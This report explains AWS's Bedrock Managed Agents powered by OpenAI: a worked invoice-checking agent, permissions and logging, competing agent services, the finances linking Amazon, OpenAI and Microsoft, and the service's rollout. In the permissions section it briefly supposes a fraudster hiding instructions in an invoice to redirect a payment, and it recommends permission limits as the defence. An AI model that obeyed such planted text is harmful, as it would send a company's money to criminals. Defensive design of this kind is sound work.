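### An invoice that takes three days

Suppose a furniture maker orders 220 boards from a timber supplier, but its warehouse records only 200 arriving. The supplier bills it for all 220 at $85 each, a total of $18,700. With Managed Agents, the furniture maker could handle the invoice like this.

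On Monday, the company's software starts an agent and passes it the invoice. The harness gives the model a list of tools and the company's skill for checking invoices. The skill is a page or two of instructions that tell the agent to compare the invoice with the order and the warehouse record, ask the supplier about any difference, and get a manager's approval for anything over $10,000. The model requests both records and finds that 20 boards are missing. It writes to the supplier, saves its findings and stops.

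The supplier replies on Tuesday that the other 20 boards came on a second truck. The reply restarts the agent, and the harness gives the model Monday's findings so it doesn't have to start over. The agent searches the warehouse records and finds the 20 boards under a different delivery number. The invoice is correct, but it is over $10,000, so the agent prepares the payment and sends the manager the evidence.

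The manager approves the payment in the accounting system on Wednesday. The accounting system then pays the supplier, and the agent records the case as closed.

#### Where the information stays

The agent's working notes stay in the service's memory, and any spreadsheet it makes goes into its computing space. AgentCore can also attach a customer's own S3 storage to an agent and give each session its own folder, according to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Managed Agents may not offer the same setting, so a company would need to check before designing around it.

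Some of what the agent remembers will still be useful next month. If it remembers that this supplier often splits deliveries, it can look for a second truck before sending an email. But it can remember a wrong conclusion for just as long, so the company should keep orders, approvals and payments in its accounting system and have the agent look them up each time instead of relying on its memory.

An agent can also cost money while it waits. AgentCore normally charges for the computing an agent uses, but customers can reserve a minimum amount of processing power and memory at a lower rate, which they then pay for until the session ends. If the invoice agent worked for six minutes between Monday morning and Wednesday afternoon but kept its session open throughout, the company would pay for more than 50 hours of that minimum. Saving the notes and ending the session each time would cost less.

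#### Whose permissions the agent uses

Managed Agents gives every agent its own AWS identity, which makes it easier to tell agents' actions from employees'. In April, Altman was unsure whether an employee's agent should use the employee's account or have its own. He thought agents might eventually sign in as the employee but mark themselves as agents.

The furniture maker could let this identity read invoices, orders and deliveries, and add payments to a queue. The identity should not be able to release a payment or change a supplier's bank details. A fraudster might hide text in an invoice telling the agent to send the money to a new account. The model may well ignore that instruction, but if it didn't, these permissions would prevent the agent from carrying it out.

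For the same reason, the company shouldn't rely on the skill alone to make the agent wait for approval. The skill is only text, which a model can overlook. If only the manager's account can release payments, the approval step still works when the model makes a mistake. AWS permissions don't automatically cover the accounting system if another company runs it, so the furniture maker would have to set the same limits there.

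#### What the logs show

In *Bedrock Managed Agents Powered by OpenAI*, Vaughan (2026) expected AWS's CloudTrail log to include every tool call, file read and API call. He wrote this two days after the limited preview began, so it's worth testing. CloudTrail doesn't record reads of individual files in S3 by default, so the furniture maker may have to turn that logging on.

An action log can show that the agent read the second delivery record at 2:10 p.m. and queued $18,700 a minute later, but not why the agent treated the two deliveries as one order. An auditor wants that explanation too, so the agent should write it into the case file, along with the delivery numbers, so a person can check it against the records.

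Vaughan also expected Bedrock's content filters, called guardrails, to work with Managed Agents. In April, Amazon listed guardrails among the controls for OpenAI's models on Bedrock but didn't mention them for Managed Agents. A company that needs guardrails should therefore test them with a request they ought to block.

### Who provides which part

OpenAI provides the models and the harness, and AWS runs both. AgentCore provides the default computing environment, and the customer provides the data, skills and permissions. Garman told Stratechery that "the whole thing kind of stays within your VPC", meaning the part of AWS that the customer controls. This is slightly imprecise, since AWS runs Bedrock's models in its own accounts. In practice, AWS promises that neither the agent nor its requests to the model leave AWS.

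Customers call AWS when something goes wrong, and AWS brings in OpenAI if it can't fix a bug on its own. This should spare the furniture maker from having to work out whether the model or the harness caused a failure. But only OpenAI can change the model, so some problems will still involve both companies.

### Building on AgentCore instead

AgentCore is a set of parts that developers can combine with any model. According to AWS, its Gateway turns existing software into tools for agents, and its Identity component lets agents sign in to AWS and outside services. AgentCore also works with open-source frameworks for building agents, such as LangGraph and CrewAI, and has observability tools for tracing what an agent did.

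Garman expected some developers to keep assembling agents from these parts, as some people still build their own computers, but he thought the "vast majority" would want something easier.

AgentCore has since become easier to use as well, because it now has its own harness, which can plan, search the web, work with files, summarize long conversations and delegate to subagents. In November, its recommended model in AWS's commercial Regions was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but customers can choose another. So a company that wants a ready-made harness no longer has to limit itself to one developer's models.

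AWS also began offering a direct equivalent from Anthropic in early December. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced a preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, which combines Anthropic's harness with AWS's controls. In April, about seven months earlier, Stratechery had asked Garman whether AWS would do this for other models, and he said it was focused on OpenAI "right now" and that "the fullness of time is a long time".

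Anthropic built the new service, Claude Managed Agents, and AWS operates it. The agents' tools and code run in the customer's AWS account, and the customer can set permissions for each agent and session, according to oaoage's *Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock* (2026). The preview covers 14 Regions. Suggested uses include updating old software and collecting evidence for audits, as 杨's *AWS 联合 Anthropic 推出 Claude Managed Agents* (2026) also reports.

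Customers pay for the Claude models and AWS resources their agents use, with no additional fee for the service. AWS's product page for the OpenAI version doesn't give a price. The furniture maker should ask for one before comparing the two, since an agent that makes hundreds of model calls could cost more in tokens than in service fees.

OpenAI also sells its own version, the Agents API, which it launched on September 10 with the Codex harness "fully managed by OpenAI" (OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026)). Altman had told Stratechery that OpenAI was building Bedrock Managed Agents exclusively with Amazon, but he was answering a question about other clouds. OpenAI evidently kept the right to offer the same harness itself.

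| Service | Harness | Models | Operator | Stage in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Managed Agents | OpenAI's | OpenAI's | AWS | Public preview |
| Claude Managed Agents for Bedrock | Anthropic's | Claude | AWS | Preview |
| AgentCore | AWS's or the customer's | Any | AWS and the customer | In production use |
| Agents API | OpenAI's | OpenAI's | OpenAI | Beta |

By late 2025, Google's Vertex AI Agent Engine and Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service both ran agents on models from several developers, which made them more like AgentCore than Managed Agents. Microsoft's service is the more obvious alternative for a company that wants OpenAI's models and keeps its data on Azure.

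Where the furniture maker keeps its data probably matters more than small differences in features. If its orders and invoices are already on AWS, any of the three Bedrock options can use them without a new connection to another cloud. The Agents API would make more sense if the company already used OpenAI directly and had little on AWS.

### Why join the model and the harness?

Altman told Stratechery that he no longer saw the model and the harness as "entirely separable". When Codex does something impressive, he often can't tell whether the model or the harness was responsible. OpenAI develops the two together, both in the harness's prompts and in the later stages of training. For example, OpenAI didn't at first think of building tool use deeply into training, but it gradually became part of the process.

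A model trained with a particular harness has practiced using that harness's tools and instructions. In a different harness, it may choose the wrong tool or take unnecessary steps. Altman also argued that convenience was only part of the benefit, because there are things developers "just can't reliably get to work at all" with separate pieces.

Garman gave the more practical reason that AWS and OpenAI could do once much of the integration work that every customer had been doing separately. That argument doesn't depend on training the model and harness together, and it applies equally to AgentCore's harness with Claude or any other model.

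There is some evidence that the harness makes a large difference. In a Substack article on open-source harnesses, rickhigh reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent by changing the harness on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model also used about a sixth as many output tokens. These are OpenAI's figures for puzzles, so they don't show how much a harness would improve an invoice agent. They also don't show that the harness has to come from the model's developer.

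#### The cost of depending on one developer

A company that uses Managed Agents can move to a newer OpenAI model, but not to Claude or Gemini. If OpenAI raises its prices or falls behind, the company has to accept that or rebuild its agents. AWS sells managed services from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which protects AWS from this risk but not a customer that builds on only one of them.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* describes a trade-off between frameworks that accept any model and a model developer's own toolkit. The frameworks are flexible but often don't use the best models' full capabilities. The developer's toolkit stays closer to the model but can make it harder to see how the harness works.

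Some parts of the furniture maker's setup would be easier to move off Bedrock Managed Agents than others. The invoice procedure is plain text, and AWS's registry for agents already stores skills in a published format that other harnesses can use. The company's database and AWS permissions could stay where they are if it moved to AgentCore or Claude Managed Agents. The accumulated memory would be harder to move, and the company would have to test everything again because another model might respond differently to the same instructions.

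OpenAI has published the code for the Codex harness, which gives customers some protection if Managed Agents disappears. OpenAI also provides the Agents SDK, a toolkit that developers run themselves. The SDK includes approvals, tracing and the ability to resume work, and it supports more than 100 models, according to a summary on daily.dev. But a company that chose a managed service to avoid running this software may lack the staff to take it over.

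Altman said in the same interview that OpenAI used to need special instructions in its prompts that smarter models later made unnecessary, which weakens the case for accepting this dependence. If that continues, a good general harness may be enough for routine work such as invoices, even if harder jobs still get the best results from a matched model and harness. A company with a simple, well-defined process should probably start with AgentCore, and use Managed Agents if the OpenAI harness does noticeably better in a test.

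### From limited preview to public preview

Bedrock Managed Agents, OpenAI's models and Codex all entered limited preview on April 28. When the models and Codex became generally available in June, AWS still listed Managed Agents under "What's next", according to HKU SPACE's repost of the AWS article *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available* (2026).

On December 1, OpenAI described the service as "available in public preview" for building agents that keep their context during longer tasks. It listed the service among products that customers could already use, so the preview had probably begun earlier, perhaps at OpenAI's DevDay conference on September 29. The company made more than 20 announcements there, including agents that can take on continuing roles (OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026)).

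The delay is understandable. AWS can test a model by sending it requests and measuring the answers, but an agent service also has to recover when a machine fails on the second day of a job, without paying an invoice twice. It must keep each customer's memory separate and make permissions work for every tool. Altman said in April that there might be 50 problems like agents' accounts still to solve.

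### What is missing for production use

Bedrock Managed Agents' most important shortcoming is that the service is still in preview and has no reliability guarantee. Under AWS's preview terms, the furniture maker could lose months of agent memory when the final version is released, and it should keep suppliers' bank details out of its tests unless AWS says otherwise.

Companies also need a way to control updates. OpenAI promotes the Agents API as a way to build with "an evolving Codex harness", and AWS warns that the default settings of AgentCore's own harness can change. An update may bring improvements, but it could also make an invoice agent more likely to miss duplicate bills. Before using Managed Agents in production, a company should find out whether it can stay on one version of the model and harness until it has tested the next.

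Bedrock Managed Agents can run an agent, but it can't determine which payments need a manager's approval or clean up a warehouse's inconsistent records, so many companies may also need help with the design. In December, OpenAI and AWS launched a joint program that provides engineers to help customers put AI into production, Newsroom America reports.

Independent tests of Managed Agents are still hard to find. AWS and Amazon quote two companies, but neither gave an error rate, a cost or a comparison with another service. Box, which manages companies' documents, said the combination "will result in" agents that learn what works over time. Salesforce called the service "a really exciting step forward" while promoting one of its own products.

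A company can learn more by testing agents on its own records. The furniture maker could take 200 old invoices whose correct outcomes it knows, replace the bank details, and run them through both Managed Agents and an agent built on AgentCore. The test should include duplicates, split deliveries and a few attempted frauds, and some jobs should be restarted halfway through to see whether the agent repeats an action. AgentCore has a tool, in public preview, that can run these cases automatically.

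The company should count different kinds of mistakes separately. An agent that sends 30 of the 200 invoices to a person unnecessarily wastes perhaps five minutes of staff time on each, or two and a half hours in total. An agent that handles 199 correctly but queues one duplicate payment of $18,700 could cost much more, especially if the manager has got used to approving whatever it sends.

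## How does money move between Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft?

Amazon has invested $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI has promised to spend $138 billion on AWS. When an AWS customer pays for an OpenAI model, AWS keeps an undisclosed cut and OpenAI gets the rest. OpenAI also owes Microsoft a share of its revenue. OpenAI spends about twice as much as it earns, so it can't meet its computing commitments from sales alone and depends on investors, some of which are also its suppliers.

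These are the main payments among the three companies:

| From | To | Payment | Known amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | OpenAI | Purchase of OpenAI stock | $50 billion, all paid by July 31, 2026 |
| OpenAI | AWS | Computing | $138 billion over about eight years |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Azure services | $250 billion |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Share of OpenAI's revenue | Reportedly 20 percent, through 2030, up to a secret cap |
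| AWS | OpenAI | OpenAI's part of sales on Bedrock | Not public |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | Share of Microsoft's sales of OpenAI products | None since April 2026 |

### Amazon's $50 billion

On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI's preferred stock on March 31 and another $35 billion later, both at about $688 a share. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, gives the terms of the second purchase and includes a partly redacted copy of the agreement.

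Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it wanted. Two events would force it to buy them all:

- **A milestone.** If OpenAI reached it, Amazon would have five business days to pay after receiving notice. Amazon blacked out what the milestone was.
- **A US stock market listing.** Amazon would have to pay four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of its plans, or five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its registration statement, whichever came later.

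The obligation would lapse at the end of 2028, or earlier if the companies ended their Joint Collaboration Agreement, under which AWS offers services built on OpenAI's models. Amazon also blacked out a set of conditions headed "Commercial Agreements". Amazon could probably have withheld the money if OpenAI had broken some of its commercial promises.

Amazon has paid OpenAI the full $50 billion it agreed to invest. It paid $15 billion in the first quarter, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after June 30, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, which cites Amazon's July 31 filing. 金融界's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same quarterly report, gives the same amounts.

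Amazon did not say why it paid the rest. The listing almost certainly didn't require it to, because that deadline depended on a public registration statement and OpenAI is only known to have filed confidentially. The second-quarter payment was probably voluntary, since either the listing or the secret milestone would normally have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares at once. Amazon paid the final $21.3 billion either by choice or because OpenAI had reached the milestone.

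The Information reported in February that the conditions for the payment could include OpenAI reaching AGI. Sam Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," which GeekWire took as a sign that this deal had no AGI clause. But Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI, so his remark doesn't rule out a payment triggered by it. However, OpenAI is unlikely to have reached AGI without announcing it, so a business milestone or a voluntary purchase seems more likely.

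Amazon had a decent reason to pay early. The price was fixed in February, so Amazon gained little by waiting and risked losing the shares if the agreement lapsed. The February round valued OpenAI at about $850 billion. By November, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If the share price has risen in proportion, Amazon's stake of just under 6 percent is now worth roughly $73 billion.

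Amazon can't easily turn that gain into cash yet. Its preferred stock will convert to common stock when OpenAI lists, but Amazon expects a lock-up period during which it can't sell. OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027.

The early payment also changed the companies' bargaining positions. Until July, ending the collaboration would have cost OpenAI whatever Amazon hadn't yet invested. Now OpenAI has all the money and Amazon has its shares, whether or not the collaboration lasts.

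### Where does a customer's $100 go?

When a customer pays for GPT-6 Astra through Bedrock, AWS collects the money, keeps a cut and passes the rest to OpenAI. Neither company has published the split.

OpenAI then owes Microsoft a share, as it does on sales through other clouds, until its payments reach the cap the two companies agreed on in April. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s models are now available everywhere* puts the share at 20 percent, but the companies' announcement gave neither the percentage nor the cap.

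Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of what it earns through them, according to a Reuters analysis cited in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. This is the best available benchmark for AWS's cut, but OpenAI's terms may be quite different. The table therefore also shows a 40 percent cut, an arbitrary figure for a case in which AWS has to cover the cost of running the model from its share.

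| Who gets the $100 | If AWS keeps 16% (assumption) | If AWS keeps 40% (assumption) |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $16.00 | $40.00 |
| Microsoft | $16.80 | $12.00 |
| OpenAI | $67.20 | $48.00 |

Both columns also assume that Microsoft gets 20 percent of what OpenAI receives. If Microsoft instead gets 20 percent of the hospital's full payment, it receives $20 and OpenAI keeps $64 or $40. Once OpenAI's payments to Microsoft reach the cap, Microsoft gets nothing more and OpenAI keeps $84 or $60.

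In the first column, Microsoft earns slightly more than AWS from a sale on AWS, without running the model or dealing with the hospital. Microsoft can also gain as a shareholder, since it owns about 27 percent of OpenAI.

OpenAI's part of the hospital's payment has to cover research, training and staff, and possibly the chips that processed the hospital's requests. The companies haven't said whether AWS charges OpenAI for those chips or pays for them out of its own cut. If OpenAI pays, some of the hospital's money goes from AWS to OpenAI and back to AWS.

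If the hospital spent the same $100 directly with OpenAI, OpenAI would keep $80 after paying Microsoft. If it bought through Azure, OpenAI might get nothing, because Microsoft stopped sharing that revenue in April. The unpublished contracts may include other payments, but on the published terms, OpenAI has a clear financial reason to prefer that a customer use AWS.

A 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue would bring Microsoft $10 billion a year if OpenAI's annual revenue were $50 billion and all of it counted. The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* points out that Microsoft's net gain from the April terms depends on what it used to pay OpenAI compared with what it will still receive, and neither figure is public.

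### Why OpenAI's revenue was both $70 billion and $50 billion

Sales through a cloud partner also make it harder to say how much revenue OpenAI has. On September 29, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearing $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Nine days later, the figure was $50 billion. The difference comes from how partner sales are counted, not from a drop in customer spending.

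An AI company that sells through a cloud provider can count revenue gross, recording everything the customer paid and listing the provider's cut as an expense, or net, recording only the part it receives. Anthropic counts gross, while OpenAI counts certain partner sales net (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Accounting professor Francine McKenna told Axios that the choice depends on the company's role in the sale, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

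The method changes revenue but not profit. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud provider keeps $16 and the AI company has $60 of other costs:

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cloud provider's cut, as an expense | $16 | – |
| Other costs | $60 | $60 |
| Profit | $24 | $24 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 24% | 29% |

The company that counts gross looks bigger, and the one that counts net looks more efficient, although they have made exactly the same sale.

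Investors reasonably wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, so OpenAI gave them a revenue figure adjusted to Anthropic's method. That figure then circulated as if it were OpenAI's ordinary revenue.

The $20 billion adjustment is surprisingly large. If OpenAI's partners kept only 16 percent of sales, they would need $125 billion of annual sales to create a gap that size, which is more than the adjusted total of $70 billion. They would have to keep an average of 29 percent if all $70 billion had come through them, or 57 percent if half had. Microsoft's resales through Azure could explain much of the gap. If OpenAI receives nothing from those resales, their full value is included in gross revenue but none of it in net revenue.

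Accounting alone doesn't explain Anthropic's lead, however. In the second quarter, Anthropic reported $11.5 billion in revenue and OpenAI reported $6.7 billion, according to KSL. Half of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud partners last year. If that was still true, and the partners kept 16 percent of those sales, subtracting their share would reduce Anthropic's figure only to about $10.6 billion.

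The $50 billion is also an annualized figure based on September's sales, not revenue OpenAI has earned in any year. Mills notes that public-market investors will prefer actual revenue.

### Can OpenAI pay for what it has promised to buy?

OpenAI's actual revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Its losses grew too:

| Billions of dollars | Second quarter | Third quarter |
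|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Adjusted operating loss | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Costs implied by these figures | 16.8 | 20.9 |

The loss figures come from investor documents reported by The Wall Street Journal and cited in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). They exclude stock given to employees, which cost $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Including that stock, the third-quarter loss was $13.5 billion.

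OpenAI's revenue grew by 49 percent and its costs by 24 percent, so its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09. If both growth rates continued, revenue would catch up with costs in about a year.

OpenAI's third-quarter growth would be hard to sustain. To match it, the company would need nearly $15 billion in sales in the fourth quarter. September's annualized rate of almost $50 billion works out to about $12.5 billion a quarter, so sales would have to keep rising quickly. The Wall Street Journal wrote in November that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

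The AWS contracts average about $18 billion a year, or 36 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue in September. The investment bank William Blair similarly estimated $17 billion a year. GeekWire describes the $17 billion as the annual value of the additional $100 billion, but it is much closer to the annual average of the full $138 billion over eight years.

OpenAI could perhaps afford AWS alone, but it has also agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. Together, AWS and Oracle would cost $78 billion in an average year, more than one and a half times September's annualized revenue. That excludes the $250 billion for Azure, which is spread over a period the companies haven't published.

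These three commitments total $688 billion, but OpenAI has others. In November 2025, Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025) put OpenAI's total commitments at more than $1.4 trillion over five years and noted that the company had not explained how it would raise the money. That total may have changed since then. Amazon (2026) also lists a new AWS agreement with OpenAI, signed this summer or fall, in its third-quarter results but doesn't give an amount.

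Because OpenAI's suppliers are still building much of the capacity, an average overstates what OpenAI owes now and understates what it will owe later. The public terms also don't show how much OpenAI could delay, or what it would pay for computing it didn't use.

OpenAI's position looked worse in April, when AWS began offering its models. The company had missed several monthly revenue targets, and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had reportedly warned colleagues that it might struggle to fund its computing if growth didn't speed up. The Next Web reported that OpenAI expected to burn $25 billion in cash in 2026 and hoped for $30 billion in revenue. Growth has since sped up. If revenue was about $5 billion in the first quarter, in line with the rate at the start of the year, and reaches $12.5 billion in the fourth, the total for 2026 will be about $34 billion.

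OpenAI internally projects a total cash outflow of about $278 billion from 2026 through 2030, according to *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026), a secondhand account of Financial Times reporting. That averages $56 billion a year, and at that rate Amazon's full $50 billion would last less than 11 months.

OpenAI can probably pay its bills next year, since investors still seem willing to fund it at a higher valuation. To pay them in 2029, it will need much more revenue, further fundraising or smaller commitments. A stock market listing would give it access to more investors, but they would also see its losses every quarter.

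### Are suppliers paying for their own sales?

When Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI promised to spend another $100 billion on AWS. Critics call this kind of arrangement circular financing. A supplier invests in its customer, the customer spends the money with the supplier, and the supplier reports the spending as revenue. Demand can then look stronger than it would if the customer had to rely on its own earnings. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both the investment and the sales.

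In November 2025, Axios described investors' growing concern that AI companies were pledging giant sums, "often with each other", without enough revenue to support them. The February funding round added to this pattern, with Nvidia investing $30 billion in OpenAI alongside Amazon. AWS uses Nvidia's chips to serve OpenAI, so some of Nvidia's money could pass through OpenAI and AWS and return to Nvidia.

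Amazon responds that it can't build data centers fast enough. Chief executive Andy Jassy told investors in October that AWS installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). In April, Matt Garman said that demand for AI services exceeded the supply of computing power and that OpenAI "would gladly take more capacity from us".

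Garman's example is weak because a company spending investors' money may want far more chips than its customers will pay for, so the financial figures are a better test.

#### Does Amazon's money cover OpenAI's AWS bill?

Amazon's $50 billion covers 36 percent of OpenAI's $138 billion AWS bill, so OpenAI has to find at least $88 billion elsewhere. But Amazon paid its full amount within about five months, while OpenAI pays AWS over many years. At the average rate, $50 billion would cover almost three years of OpenAI's AWS bills, and probably longer if the early bills are smaller.

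Outsiders cannot trace how OpenAI spends Amazon's money, which could just as well go to Oracle. More importantly, OpenAI would have had much more trouble signing the contract without new investment, and Amazon supplied almost half of the $110 billion announced that day.

#### Does AWS depend on OpenAI for its growth?

AWS's revenue was $46 billion in the third quarter, up 39 percent from about $33 billion a year earlier. If OpenAI paid the average rate under its contracts, it accounted for about $4.5 billion of that revenue, or a third of the increase. Without that money, AWS would still have grown by about 26 percent. OpenAI is probably paying less than the average this early in its contracts, which would make AWS even less dependent on it.

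So most of AWS's growth comes from customers other than OpenAI. But those customers include Anthropic, in which Amazon has also invested, and Amazon doesn't say how much of its revenue comes from OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

OpenAI matters more to AWS's future sales. AWS had $578 billion in signed contracts that it hadn't yet fulfilled, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). OpenAI's $138 billion could be up to 24 percent of that, depending on how much OpenAI has already spent. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, and much of that forecast may depend on OpenAI's ability to pay.

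#### Do OpenAI's own customers pay enough?

In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue covered about 48 percent of its adjusted costs. The other 52 percent had to come from investors, loans or cash it already had. Those costs include research and the training of future models, so the shortfall doesn't show that OpenAI loses money on each request it answers.

The criticism therefore applies more to OpenAI than to AWS. People and companies are using the chips, as Jassy says, and OpenAI's customers paid it $10 billion in three months. But a shortage of chips shows only that companies want to use them at current prices, not that AI developers can charge enough to pay for the chips without regular cash from their suppliers.

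#### What does Amazon risk?

Amazon could survive losing its $50 billion investment in OpenAI. AWS alone made an operating profit of $17.8 billion in the third quarter, and three such quarters would more than cover the loss. The data centers are the larger risk. Amazon expects to make about $220 billion in capital investments this year, mainly to build them. Over the 12 months to September, it spent $42.4 billion more on operations and equipment than it took in. Including the OpenAI shares, the outflow was about $92 billion.

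If OpenAI couldn't pay, AWS could rent the capacity reserved for OpenAI to someone else for as long as chips remained scarce. A supplier that had built something only one customer could use wouldn't have that option. But OpenAI would be most likely to miss its payments during a general fall in demand for AI, when AWS would have the most trouble finding another customer for the chips.

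## How quickly did the service grow, and how much is it used?

AWS had two OpenAI frontier models in full service on June 1, 2026, and at least nine by late October. Neither company has published how much customers use them. OpenAI said in December that its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other developer's, but it gave no figures. AWS's revenue has also grown quickly, though probably mostly for other reasons.

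### The rollout

| Date in 2026 | What became available |
|---|---|
| April 28 | Limited preview of the models, Codex and Managed Agents |
| June 1 | General availability of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex |
| June 3 | First frontier model in GovCloud, for US agencies |
| June 11 | GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 in Northern Virginia |
| July 13 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
| August 11 | Cybersecurity models, for approved customers |
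| August 17 | Routing across Regions for GPT-5.6 |
| August 24 | GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna in GovCloud |
| September 8 | GPT-6 Astra |
| October | Wider access from Southeast Asia and Canada |
| By October 29 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol; public preview of Managed Agents |
| November 9 | ChatGPT Enterprise in AWS Marketplace |
| December 1 | Joint engineering teams; newer cybersecurity models |

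The July 13 date for GPT-5.6 comes from AWS's technical documentation and Classmethod. The July 9 date in Amazon's log is the day OpenAI released the models to its own customers.

Government customers got GPT-5.4 on GovCloud two days after it became generally available elsewhere, but they waited six weeks for GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) does not include Sol, the strongest GPT-5.6 model.

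New models arrive so often that a company could spend much of its time testing replacements. AWS has promised to keep GPT-5.6 Sol available until at least July 13, 2027, so an insurer that built its claims software on Sol in July can skip a few releases and switch when it suits the business.

#### Have the GPT-6.2 models arrived?

GPT-6.2 Astra has probably reached Bedrock, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT Work, Codex and its own API on November 17 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A price tracker listed Bedrock prices for Astra the next day.

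On December 1, OpenAI wrote that developers on AWS could build with "Astra and our other frontier models", but gave no version number. It described only GPT-6.2 Cyber as still to come. A company that wants either of the general GPT-6.2 models should check that its Bedrock account offers the model before planning around it.

### Which Regions can use the models?

In June, customers had to send requests to one of a few US Regions. GPT-5.5 ran only in Ohio until AWS added Northern Virginia ten days after the launch. AWS made a bigger change on August 17, when it let customers call GPT-5.6 through one Region and have another process the request.

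By early November, AWS's documentation listed 32 Regions from which customers could call GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers could keep all processing within one Region only in Northern Virginia and Ohio. In another four Regions, two in the United States and two in Canada, they could keep it within North America. The remaining 26 offered only global routing, so a bank in Singapore could call Sol through its local Region but could not control which country processed the text.

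Canadian customers could already use GPT-5.6 in August. The October expansion gave them access to seven OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, through AWS's Regions in central Canada and Calgary, according to AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026). However, requests made from Canada may be processed outside the country.

The limits on where AWS processes requests probably make the early customer base more American than the list of 32 Regions suggests.

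### ChatGPT Enterprise and the joint engineering teams

Bedrock mainly serves developers. Since November 9, AWS has also sold ChatGPT Enterprise, which office workers can use without building software. Eligible customers can also buy versions for health care and financial services, according to Newsroom America's *ChatGPT Enterprise Launches in AWS Marketplace* (2026).

OpenAI promises Marketplace customers the same features as its direct customers, with new ones available at the same time. It can do this because it runs ChatGPT Enterprise itself, while AWS handles the sale. Bedrock still lacks some features of OpenAI's API.

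John Peterson, chief technology officer of the security company Sophos, said that buying this way "removes friction that often slows enterprise AI adoption." The arrangement also makes sales figures harder to interpret. If a company with 5,000 ChatGPT users moves its existing contract from OpenAI to AWS Marketplace, AWS records a large sale even though ChatGPT use hasn't increased.

In June, OpenAI argued that selling through AWS removed one of the biggest barriers to adoption. Under a joint engineering program, AWS and OpenAI will send "forward deployed engineers" after the purchase to work with a customer's staff to build and launch its AI systems. The OpenAI Deployment Company also supplies engineers, and all of them work in the customer's AWS environment.

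Newsroom America reports that the companies call themselves the first cloud provider and AI developer to staff such teams jointly. The teams could help a company whose project has stalled because its data is messy or its old software has no API. But engineers are much harder to add than computing capacity, so the program will probably reach large customers first. It is hard to judge how much difference the program can make without a headcount or a price.

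### What does OpenAI's growth claim mean?

OpenAI made its strongest public claim about adoption on December 1, when it wrote that its models had "grown faster than any other provider" on Bedrock, where they had been running for "less than 6 months". It did not say whether it was measuring tokens, spending or customers.

A growth rate says very little when the starting point is close to zero. Suppose a new developer and an established one had these monthly sales on Bedrock:

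| | June | November | Growth | Increase in monthly sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New developer | $1 million | $30 million | 30-fold | $29 million |
| Established developer | $300 million | $600 million | 2-fold | $300 million |

In this invented example, the new developer grew much faster, but the established one added about ten times as much business and is still 20 times as large. OpenAI's real sales could be far higher than the example's, and its statement would still be true.

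The claim would be impressive if OpenAI meant that its models added more dollars of business than Anthropic's in the same months, but much less so if it was comparing each developer's first six months on Bedrock. The service's total token volume has grown nearly 17-fold in a year, so a developer that joined a year earlier started in a far smaller market.

It is also unclear when OpenAI started counting. "Less than 6 months" roughly fits a start on June 1, when the frontier models became generally available. But OpenAI's open-weight models had thousands of customers on Bedrock by then, and counting that use would raise the starting point and lower the growth rate.

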